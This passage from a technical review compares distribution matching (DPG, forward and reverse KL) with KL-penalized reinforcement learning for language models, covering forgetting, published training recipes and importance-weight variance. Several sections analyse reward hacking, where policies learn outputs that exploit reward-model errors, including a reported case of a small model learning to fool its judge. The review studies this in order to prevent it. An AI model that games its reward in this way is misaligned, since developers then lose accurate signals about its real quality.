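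With forward KL, this second part imitates the base model's correct answers, as Self-SFT does. The difference is that the filter removes little on near-perfect prompts. At a pass rate of 75%, the filtered target has a KL of only 0.29 from the base model, so imitating it mostly keeps the policy where it is. The policy learns from fresh samples on harder prompts.

The main experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Bird, a set of database questions answered in SQL. Spider contains questions about other databases, and the mathematics column averages six benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. "Single" means accuracy with one answer, generated by taking the most probable token at each step.

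| Method | Bird, single | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
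| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

In pass@16, forward KL had no advantage over the reverse-KL penalty on Bird, but it scored five points higher on Spider and more than 12 points higher on mathematics. DPH-RL also did better when the training task was mathematics. The Llama model averaged a pass@k of 54.4% with forward KL and 49.6% with reverse KL, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL.

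*The Choice of Divergence* attributes these differences to the direction of the KL, but the methods also apply the penalty to different prompts. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the reverse-KL baseline penalized the policy on exploration prompts, where the policy most needs to change. The penalty's weight therefore had to stay small, and above 0.02 the model learned less than with DAPO, which has no penalty. The reported baseline used a weight of 0.01, while the Jensen-Shannon run in the table used 0.2 on prompts where the model didn't need to learn.

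The α-divergences provide a partial check because they vary the direction within DPH-RL. Here α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL, the opposite of the numbering in the Lean experiments. On Spider, pass@16 rose steadily from 80.1% at α = 0.2 to 85.7% with forward KL, so direction seems to matter there. On mathematics, α = 0.2 already scored 57.9%, which closes about three quarters of the gap between the reverse-KL baseline and forward KL. Most of the protection on unrelated tasks therefore probably came from the choice of prompts and the stored answers. A run with reverse KL on only the near-perfect prompts would settle this.

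*DyJR* (2026) isolates the effect of KL direction better, because one of its ablations changed only the divergence. The method penalizes divergence from recent versions of the policy. Average accuracy in mathematics was 34.1% with Jensen-Shannon, 32.5% with forward KL and 29.4% with reverse KL, compared with 29.8% for GRPO. Replacing the recent versions with a fixed reference model lowered the Jensen-Shannon result to 31.7%, so the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice between some of the divergences. These scores measure learning on the trained subject and provide little evidence about forgetting.

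### What each study counts as forgetting

How much GRPO appears to forget depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy on other tasks and found that RL lost almost nothing. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that GRPO lost eight points of pass@k on mathematics. A single model can show both patterns. On Spider, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy by two points, while pass@16 fell by almost 13. A user would therefore notice the forgetting only when sampling many answers to a question and checking them.

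The DPG papers mostly measured the quality and variety of outputs on the training task. Korbak and colleagues did this using BLEU, ROUGE-L and the structure of generated code. The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | What the target contains | Who produces the samples | What counts as forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional DPG | base model's passing answers | current policy | lower quality or variety on the training task |
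| SFT in Chen and colleagues | a larger model's correct answers | the larger model | lower accuracy on other tasks |
| Self-SFT in Chen and colleagues | base model's correct answers | base model, once | lower accuracy on other tasks |
| GRPO in Chen and colleagues | base model tilted by reward | current policy | lower accuracy on other tasks |
| GRPO in Shenfeld and colleagues | no unique target, since β = 0 | current policy | lower accuracy on other tasks |
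| Oracle SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues | base model's correct labels | the target itself | lower accuracy on clothing images |
| DPH-RL | base model's correct answers on near-perfect prompts, reward elsewhere | base model and current policy | lower pass@k on the same and other tasks |

Unlike ordinary SFT, DPG has a target that includes the base model's distribution, and it trains on samples from the current policy. For both reasons it should forget less than SFT, so the evidence against SFT doesn't apply to it. But neither is a reason to expect DPG to forget less than KL-penalized RL, because RL's tilted target also includes the base model's distribution and RL also trains on the policy's samples.

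The prompts also determine which behavior the target protects. In the first DPG experiments, GPT-2 wrote without prompts, so its target covered everything it could write. A target for translation prompts specifies only translations. Two policies can match it equally well and still summarize very differently, because behavior on other prompts depends on how training changes the shared weights. The early claim that forward KL protects the base model's abilities is therefore much weaker for models that answer prompts.

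### A test at equal reward

None of these studies compares how much DPG and KL-penalized RL forget on unrelated tasks at equal reward. Go and colleagues came close when they restored GPT-2's ability to summarize by matching the original model, but that experiment had no new task to learn. The experiment with oracle labels had a new task and used DPG's target, but only in a toy network.

A proper test could train copies of one instruction-following model toward the same tilted target, some with forward KL and others with reverse KL, using samples from the current policy in both cases. Researchers would vary the learning rate for each method and compare checkpoints with the same average reward on held-out prompts. A third set of runs, using forward KL with samples from the base model, would isolate the effect of the sampler. For each checkpoint, researchers would measure accuracy and pass@k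 on unrelated tasks, and the variety of outputs on the training task.

The choice of task matters because RL often causes too little forgetting for a difference between methods to be detectable. On MMLU and Countdown, GRPO's average drop was at most 0.2 points in the larger models. By comparison, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.7 points if each answers 10,000 questions with about 50% accuracy and their errors are independent. A better test would be to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama on IFEval with several random seeds. GRPO lost 3.4 points there and REINFORCE lost 7.7. IFEval was also the only task on which removing the KL penalty changed the Llama models' balance between gain and drop.

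## Whether a fixed target still rewards exploits of the reward model

In the theorem-proving experiments, Lean's checker could serve as an error-free reward. A reward model trained on human choices makes mistakes, and the policy often learns to take advantage of them during fine-tuning. An exploit is an output that the reward scores highly but the designers didn't want, and a policy that learns to produce exploits is said to hack the reward. Distribution matching can also favor exploits because its tilted target is made from the same scores, even though it aims for a fixed distribution instead of the highest possible score, as RL does.

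### Errors in the target

For any two texts x and y, the tilted target has the ratio

p(x)/p(y) = (a(x)/a(y))·exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators. If the base model is equally likely to produce two images and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often, by a factor exponential in the difference between their rewards. The formula contains no divergence between policy and target, so a policy that matches the target exactly reproduces the reward model's errors, whether it was trained with forward KL, reverse KL or another divergence.

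Suppose the base model writes good answers 10% of the time and an exploit once in a million answers. Good answers get a reward of 1, exploits get 3, and all other answers get 0. If exploits are worthless, the share of good answers measures true quality.

| Target | Exploits | Good answers | Other answers | Average reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.02% | 45% | 55% | 0.45 | 0.4 |
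| Tilted, β = 0.23 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 17% | 78% | 5% | 1.30 | 3.5 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | >99.9% | 0.02% | <0.01% | 3.00 | 13.8 |
| Filtered, accepts rewards of 1 or more | 0.001% | >99.9% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.3 |

As β falls, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of good answers peaks at 85% and then collapses. The exploit becomes more common than the good answers when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. Here that happens when 2/β > log 100,000, or β is below about 0.17. The best β is 0.23, which leaves little margin for error, and a developer who sees only the average reward can't tell how close β is to the threshold. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives the same kind of trade-off in closed form for a finite set of options with a learned reward.

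The filtered target does much better because it ignores how far a reward exceeds the threshold. Capping the reward at 1 would also reduce the exploits to 0.001% of the tilted target at β = 0.1. KL-penalized RL can use a capped reward just as easily, so the advantage does not come from distribution matching.

A filter can also fail. With a threshold of 2 instead of 1, only exploits would pass. As with the strings of digits in the translation experiment, the filtered target also protects only against exploits that the base model rarely writes. If a model asked for a difficult program wrote ten programs that merely fool the tests for every one that works, 91% of the filtered target would be exploits.

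### Policies that miss the target

Real policies match their targets imperfectly, so the choice of divergence could still affect how often they produce exploits. For example, the tilted target at β = 0.1 consists almost entirely of exploits. With forward KL, an exploit starts with a weight p/π of about a million, and a good answer with about 0.002. But in batches of 512, an exploit turns up only about once in 2,000 batches. Until one does, training proceeds as if exploits did not exist, because an estimate of Z from the samples would be about 2,200 instead of 10.7 million, and the target would appear to consist of 99.96% good answers. The first exploit can then dominate its batch. Clipping the weights reduces that sample's effect, but exploits still receive a high reward.

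A sampled exploit has a milder effect under reverse KL. Before training, r/β is 30 for the exploit, 10 for a good answer and 0 for the rest, so a single exploit affects the policy only about three times as much as a good answer. The policy may converge on good answers without ever sampling the exploit. If it samples exploits repeatedly, training will shift it toward them, because they have nearly all of the target's probability.

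Now suppose a policy can produce only one of the three groups of answers. Its reverse KL is then the logarithm of one over that group's share of the target:

| β | Only good answers | Only exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.0002 |

At β = 0.2, mode-seeking would make this policy safer than the target, because it would drop the exploits that make up 17% of the target. Forward KL would penalize dropping them. At β = 0.1, exploits are the largest group, so mode-seeking leads the policy to produce only exploits.

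In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhu, Guo and colleagues study diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They argue that reverse KL tends to match the dominant mode of the target and neglect the others, which may lead to reward hacking, so they fit the tilted target with forward KL. But if the dominant mode is good, concentrating on it reduces hacking. If it is an exploit, a policy that covers the whole target will also mostly produce exploits.

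Zhu, Guo and colleagues also say that the optimal policy samples high-reward answers in proportion to their reward, but their formula uses the exponential of the reward, which lets a rare exploit dominate the target. If the target were a(x)·r(x)/Z instead, exploits would make up only 0.003% of it in the example. The paper's algorithm normalizes the weights of the answers to each prompt to sum to one, which bounds the size of an update. At β = 0.1, however, an exploit in a group of otherwise good answers would still get nearly all the weight if the samples came from the base model.

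Forward KL may have the opposite problem of spreading probability onto poor outputs. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues that a policy with limited capacity will put probability between the target's modes, on texts that the target makes improbable. These texts usually lower the average reward, so a developer can notice them, whereas exploits raise it. A policy trained with forward KL could therefore produce more nonsense than one trained with reverse KL and still hack the reward less.

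The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) claims that policy distillation, which trains a model toward a fixed target using samples from a modified version of the pretrained model, inherently avoids over-optimization. The reason it gives is that these samples stay close to natural images or molecules, while PPO's samples can drift away. Using such samples can help, since a model rarely learns an exploit that it never sees. But they protect the model only because the sampler fails to reproduce the target. A perfect sampler for the tilted target at β = 0.1 would produce exploits more than 99.9% of the time.

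### Experiments with a gold reward

Measuring exploits requires a second, more trustworthy score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

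The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of KL(π‖a), PPO's gold score followed

R = d·(c₁ − c₂·log d),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at log d = c₁/c₂ − 1. More data and larger proxies gave better gold scores, but a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their RL runs. When they added one, the proxy score at a given KL rose, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, the benefit of a fixed β is that it gives training a stopping point. DPG toward the same target has this benefit too, and the developer still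 has to choose β without seeing the gold score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the related point that a divergence penalty can bring near-optimal true performance only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough.

Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on human preferences, and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for RL also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The best-known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), corresponds to minimizing forward KL to the optimal policy, according to *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. If so, forward KL does not prevent over-optimization. The evidence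 is indirect, though, because DPO, unlike DPG, usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, came closer to testing the target itself, because some of their experiments involved no policy training. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and weighted them by exp(r/β), where r is the reward from a proxy reward model. The weighted answers approximate the tilted target. A 70-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward for these answers. The same model had labeled the proxies' training data, which ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

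At the best β for each proxy, the gain in gold reward grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no added noise, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. So even when the tilted target was closely matched, the proxy's training data limited the gold reward. The experiments are better at revealing common errors than rare exploits, because an exploit with a probability of one in a million per answer would appear in fewer than 1% of the pools of 8,192 answers.

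Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any way of training the policy. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. If the policy's KL from the base model is at most K, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The first part of the limit, σ√(2K), is the most that any reweighting with that KL can achieve, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this part of the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Moving the policy further from the base model than the data support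 cannot raise the limit with either PPO or DPG.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later tried to prevent exploits without relying on the policy staying close to the base model. They penalize the squared size of the policy gradient. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot, and that a small gradient favors flatter peaks. In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge of grade-school mathematics, and its true reward collapsed as the gradient grew. The penalty prevented this collapse, and across their experiments it did better than a KL penalty. The theory assumes continuous actions, and the method doesn't protect against broad errors, such as a reward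 model that always scores longer answers higher.

Ackermann and colleagues also found that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy led to flatter regions where the proxy was more accurate. This is surprising given the tilted target, because each replacement applies the reward again. If a policy matched its target exactly each time, training at β = 0.5 with two replacements would equal training once at β = 0.17. In the example, the share of exploits would rise from 0.02% to 61%. Either real runs stop well short of these optima, or the proxy in those experiments had few exploits of this kind.

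He and colleagues also update their reference model, but they apply the KL penalty to only about 10% of the samples, those that the main reward model ranks much higher within a batch than two auxiliary reward models do. This applies the penalty where the reward is least reliable. The method depends on the auxiliary models not sharing the main model's mistakes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, a lower β made exploits dominant. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. They show that with some reward errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in quality, even if its KL from the base model is very small. Whether this can happen depends on how often X takes extreme values.

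A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. Suppose the base model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy could produce answers with rewards above one million once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave like the base model. The average reward would rise by at least 10, while KL(π‖a) would be only about 0.0003. The policy can make the average reward as large as it likes while the KL approaches zero by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. If V is light-tailed, the extreme rewards come from errors, and the true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's as the KL shrinks.

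The theorem requires the reward to have a finite mean and be heavy-tailed under the base model, but X and V need not be independent. It proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-reward policies. They expect worse outcomes when a controller holds the KL at a fixed value, as in Ziegler and colleagues' version of PPO. Once the average reward is high, the policy can gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

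The partition function of the tilted target is the base model's average of exp(r/β). For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every β, so distribution matching has no tilted target to match, with forward KL or any other divergence. In practice, a model with a maximum length can write only finitely many texts, so the average is finite. But if the reward has a very long tail, the few highest-scoring texts can still hold almost all of the target's probability.

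A filtered target does not have this problem with Z, but a strict threshold can lead to the same failure. Kwa and colleagues also study a filtered target, in which texts are drawn from the base model on the condition that their reward exceeds t. If the error is independent of the true value and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true value of the passing texts returns to the base model's as t rises. This happens because most texts that pass a very high threshold do so through an extreme error.

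With light tails the outlook is better. If X and V are both light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors. (They say the average true value returns to zero. It actually approaches the top of the mediocre range, because better answers need less luck, but it can't rise beyond that.)

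They examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model gave approximately normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, which suggests light tails. For random tokens, the evidence on Starling's tails was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02. In the tilted target, β would have to fall to about 0.0014 before that sequence outweighed Llama's typical texts.

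Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed that gold rewards fell under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true value explains this, since policies optimized for high error may acquire features that the true reward penalizes. They also suggest bounding the reward to guard against heavy tails, and this works for both training methods. But a bound can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

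### Forward KL as a penalty toward the base model

The case for forward KL as a penalty toward the base model is even weaker. The usual penalty, KL(π‖a), penalizes an exploit more the rarer it is under the base model. The forward penalty, KL(a‖π), penalizes the policy only for making the base model's own texts less likely.

Suppose a policy produces an exploit half the time and halves the probability of everything else. If the base model writes the exploit once in a million texts, the usual KL is 6.2 and the forward KL is 0.69. If the base model writes it once in 10¹⁰⁰ texts, the usual KL rises to 114, but the forward KL stays at 0.69.

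Maximizing the reward with a forward penalty gives the policy β·a(x)/(λ − r(x)), as the formula for reversed penalties showed. In the example with three kinds of answer, the optimal policies produce these shares of exploits:

| β | Usual penalty (tilted target) | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 82.5% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | >99.9% | 96.5% |

With the forward penalty, a tenfold change in the exploit's base probability would hardly alter these shares. The reward keeps pushing the policy toward the exploit, and the penalty does little to prevent this. In DPG, the target limits the exploit's share.

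*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats this freedom as an advantage, because the goal is for a model to find solutions that the base model cannot. The paper proves that the optimal policy under the usual penalty gives no probability to texts that the base model never produces. With a forward penalty and an added reward for entropy, such texts get a probability proportional to exp(reward / entropy coefficient). A standard language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the difference concerns texts that are extremely rare under the base model.

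Their algorithm, RAPO, applies the penalty to samples from the current policy. With ρ as the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, the penalty for a sample is

ρ·log ρ − ρ + 1.

This value is about 1 for a text that the policy produces a million times as often as the reference model, compared with 13.8 for the usual log ratio. RAPO can also flatten the reference distribution where rewards are low, to encourage the policy to try other answers.

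Deng and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and measured pass@1024 on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The results for the larger model were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| RAPO without reweighting | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| RAPO | 80.9% | 71.4% |

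Replacing the usual KL penalty with a forward KL penalty helped on the 2025 problems but hurt on the 2024 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so the differences are about two to four problems. These experiments reward answers that match a known solution, which leaves relatively little room for exploits. With a learned reward model, the same freedom to move away from the base model would mean that the trained model could produce the kinds of outputs for which the reward model has the least training data.

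*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also found that forward KL did better as a penalty toward a reference distribution, in this case one derived from the current policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found nearly the opposite in training from human feedback. When the penalty measured divergence from the policy that produced the samples, forward KL made learning steadier but final performance worse. Neither result establishes which direction of KL leads to more exploits.

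### A test with a trusted reward

No published experiment appears to have used forward and reverse KL to train policies toward the same target, tilted by a learned reward, and then scored both policies with a separate, trusted reward. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* comes closest. It treats the two directions as ways to reach the same optimal policy and measures how efficiently different methods trade an oracle reward against KL. Such a comparison can reveal exploits only if the reward used for training differs from the oracle.

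Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods. A large gold reward model would label pairs of answers from one base model, and a small proxy reward model trained on those labels would define the tilted target. Researchers would then use f-DPG to train policies toward this target at several values of β with forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, keeping the sampler, the number of samples and the optimizer the same. Each combination would need several random seeds, since whether a run finds a rare exploit depends partly on chance.

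Experiments should compare the gold rewards of policies that have the same proxy reward. Comparing policies at the same KL would be less reliable, because Gao and colleagues found that different optimization methods use very different amounts of KL to achieve similar results. Reweighting a large pool of base-model answers, as Aouad and colleagues did, would estimate the gold reward of the target itself. Policies that earned less gold reward than their target would have picked up errors in training, while policies that earned more would have failed to learn some of the target's exploits. An easier check could be to score the policies with other reward models that were not used in training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) does this for image generators.

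Researchers could test the role of sampling directly by planting an exploit. They could pick harmless phrases that the base model writes once in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 answers, and add a large bonus to the proxy reward of any answer that contains one. They would know each phrase's exact share of the target and could record when each policy first samples it and how quickly it spreads. If reverse KL spread a phrase even when it made up only a small part of the target, that would be the first direct evidence that mode-seeking invites reward hacking.

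## Why distribution matching is rare in large-scale training

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the distribution of its examples, so in a loose sense nearly every large model has gone through distribution matching. Published reports on large models rarely describe the method of the DPG papers, in which developers build a target distribution from a base model and a reward and then train toward it. They mostly describe RL, sometimes with no KL penalty.

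### Published recipes

The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained a specialist for each domain, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. It then merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, which replaced the previous version's mixed RL stage. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and training lowers its reverse KL to a teacher. The last stage of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses the same method with over 40 teachers.

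*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model with one trillion parameters, also describes a joint RL stage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes its objective, a squared loss that resembles trajectory balance. With r̄ as the average reward for the prompt, π_old as the policy that wrote the answers and τ as a weight, the average loss is

E_old[(r(x) − r̄ − τ·log(π(x)/π_old(x)))²] = Var_old[r(x) − τ·log(π(x)/π_old(x))] + τ²·KL(π_old‖π)².

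The variance is zero exactly when the new policy equals the old one tilted by the reward, so each update has an explicit target. The last term limits how far the policy moves in each update. But the target is built from the latest policy instead of the base model, so nothing in this loss stops the policy from moving ever further toward high reward over many updates.

*Vero* (2026), an open recipe for visual reasoning, omits the KL penalty to restrict the policy less. It uses GSPO, a GRPO-like algorithm that Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025. The table also includes *DeepSeekMath* and the experiments of Liu and colleagues for comparison.

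| Recipe | RL objective | KL penalty | Explicit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | β = 0.04 | none stated |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO for each specialist | settings close to earlier models | the specialists, in the last stage |
| *Kimi K2* | squared loss | toward the previous policy | previous policy tilted by reward |
| *Vero* | GSPO | none | none |
| GRPO in Liu and colleagues | GRPO | β = 0 | none |
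| GFlowRL in Liu and colleagues | squared loss with clipping | inside the loss | base model tilted by reward |

These recipes are a small sample and come mostly from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their RL objectives, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies use a method like DPG.

Even a published β may not reveal the target. GRPO usually adds to its loss an estimate of KL(π‖a) equal to ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = a(x)/π(x). According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the average value of this estimate is correct but its gradient is not, so the penalty barely restrains the policy even at a reasonable β. A short calculation shows what the gradient does instead:

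E_π[∇(ρ − log ρ − 1)] = E_π[(1 − a(x)/π(x))·∇log π(x)] = −Σ a(x)·∇log π(x) = ∇KL(a‖π).

This is the gradient of the forward penalty. Programs apply it token by token, but the effect is similar. The weight 1 − ρ can't exceed 1, so it does little, like RAPO's penalty, to discourage outputs that were very rare under the base model.

The result also matters for interpreting the Lean experiment, where GRPO with β = 0.1 and α-DPG with α = 0 performed almost equally. If that GRPO code used the common estimator, both runs followed a kind of forward KL, so their similar results are poor evidence that the direction of the divergence hardly matters.

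### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Distribution matching looks less rare once one counts methods with other names. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a base model answers each prompt many times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest as ordinary examples. For one prompt, the average update is

E_a[b(x)·∇log π(x)] = Σ a(x)·b(x)·∇log π(x) = Z·Σ p(x)·∇log π(x) = −Z·∇KL(p‖π),

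where p is the filtered target. The method therefore lowers forward KL to the same target as DPG. Kruszewski and colleagues point out the equivalence and specify that it requires a fixed set of samples from the base model.

The factor Z matters when there are many prompts. If developers pool all correct answers, easy prompts dominate training, as they did in the version of conditional DPG that replaced Z_c with a constant. Keeping an equal number of correct answers per prompt removes this bias, except for prompts with too few correct answers.

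The resemblance to DPG weakens further when training repeats the same examples, because the model then fits a small sample instead of the whole target, as probably happened with Self-SFT. It also weakens when developers keep only the shortest or best-written correct answers, which changes the target. A second round of sampling changes the target too, because a real model misses the filtered target a little and its errors become part of the new one. If the model matched the filtered target exactly, all its answers would pass the filter and the distribution would stay the same.

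Best-of-n distillation replaces the checker with a score. The base model writes n answers, a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the policy learns to imitate the winners. If ties are negligible, the target is approximately

p_n(x) = a(x)·n·F(x)^(n−1),

where F(x) is the share of base-model answers that score below x. Training on the winners minimizes forward KL to this distribution. Only the rank of an answer counts, so no answer can become more than n times as common as it was. In the earlier example with 10% good answers and one exploit in a million, the best of 16 is a good answer 81% of the time and an exploit at most 16 times in a million, far less often than under the tilted target with β = 0.1.

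Best-of-n is thus a fairly safe form of distribution matching with a learned reward, but it is limited in how much more common it can make rare answers. An answer that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts will make up less than 0.2% of the winners from groups of 16, and raising n means sampling more answers for every training example.

### When the teacher is the target

On-policy distillation fits the definition more closely than RL does, because the teacher's distribution is explicit and stays fixed. DeepSeek minimizes a weighted sum of reverse KLs to its specialists. If the weights w_i sum to one and every specialist E_i applies to a prompt, the sum equals the reverse KL to a single target, up to a constant:

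p(x) ∝ E₁(x)^w₁·E₂(x)^w₂·…

This geometric average gives an answer little probability if any heavily weighted specialist gives it very low probability. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the student as learning from the specialist relevant to the task, so the target for a mathematics problem would be mainly the mathematics specialist's distribution.

A reward still determines the target, but only through the RL runs that produced the specialists. If GRPO made a specialist's proofs monotonous, a student that matches it perfectly will write monotonous proofs too. This kind of distillation is a form of distribution matching, but it doesn't preserve the relative probabilities the base model gives to good answers, which was the goal of the DPG papers.

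A broader version of the relabeling appears in the work of Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They classify pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, distillation and RL by target and divergence. For RL with a pass/fail reward, their target is the policy's own distribution over correct answers, π⁺. The forward KL to it is

KL(π⁺‖π) = log(1/s),

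where s is the policy's pass rate. Ordinary RL maximizes s, which approximates maximizing log s when s is close to 1.

The identity holds, but the target only requires outputs to be correct. A policy that always writes the same valid proof has s = 1 and matches π⁺ perfectly. Under this definition, distribution matching is widespread, and the term no longer identifies methods that preserve variety.

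### Variance over long answers

Forward KL did worst on several GPT-2 tasks, probably because of its extreme weights, even though the texts had at most 40 tokens. The weight p(x)/π(x) is a product over all the tokens of an answer, so small differences between p and π at each token accumulate over the thousands of tokens that reasoning models write.

This example assumes that the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of these logarithms over T tokens then has a variance of 0.0025·T. If the sum is normally distributed, the effective sample fraction is exp(−0.0025·T). This fraction is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average, divided by the actual number of samples. The last column uses the square root of the weight, as α-DPG does at α = 0.5.

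| Tokens | Standard deviation of log(p/π) | Effective fraction with p/π | Effective fraction with √(p/π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 78% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 8% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | one in 70 billion | 0.2% |

At 10,000 tokens the median weight is about four in a million, although the average is 1. Almost every batch would miss the rare samples whose very large weights bring the average up to 1, so DPG would get almost no usable information about the target. Reverse KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. PPO and GRPO avoid multiplying the ratios across tokens by clipping the ratio of new to old probability separately at each token. GSPO averages the log ratio over the answer's tokens. With the same numbers, that average would have a standard deviation of 0.0005 at 10,000 tokens, but its exponential is not a true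 importance weight.

Length alone does not cause the problem. If the samples come from the base model and the target is filtered, every passing answer has weight 1/Z and every failing one has weight zero. The effective fraction is then Z, whether the answers have ten tokens or 10,000. The weights become uneven when the policy drifts from the base model in ways the target doesn't call for, such as a change of style. In the table's last row, the policy has a reverse KL of 12.5 from its target, which is a large error for any answer length.

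Some drift between sampling and training probabilities is hard to avoid in large systems. Liu and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models can route tokens differently in the two phases, so the probabilities disagree even before an update. A method that multiplies thousands of token ratios is very sensitive to these errors. Rejection sampling from a frozen model needs no such ratios, which may help explain why simple filtering is attractive.

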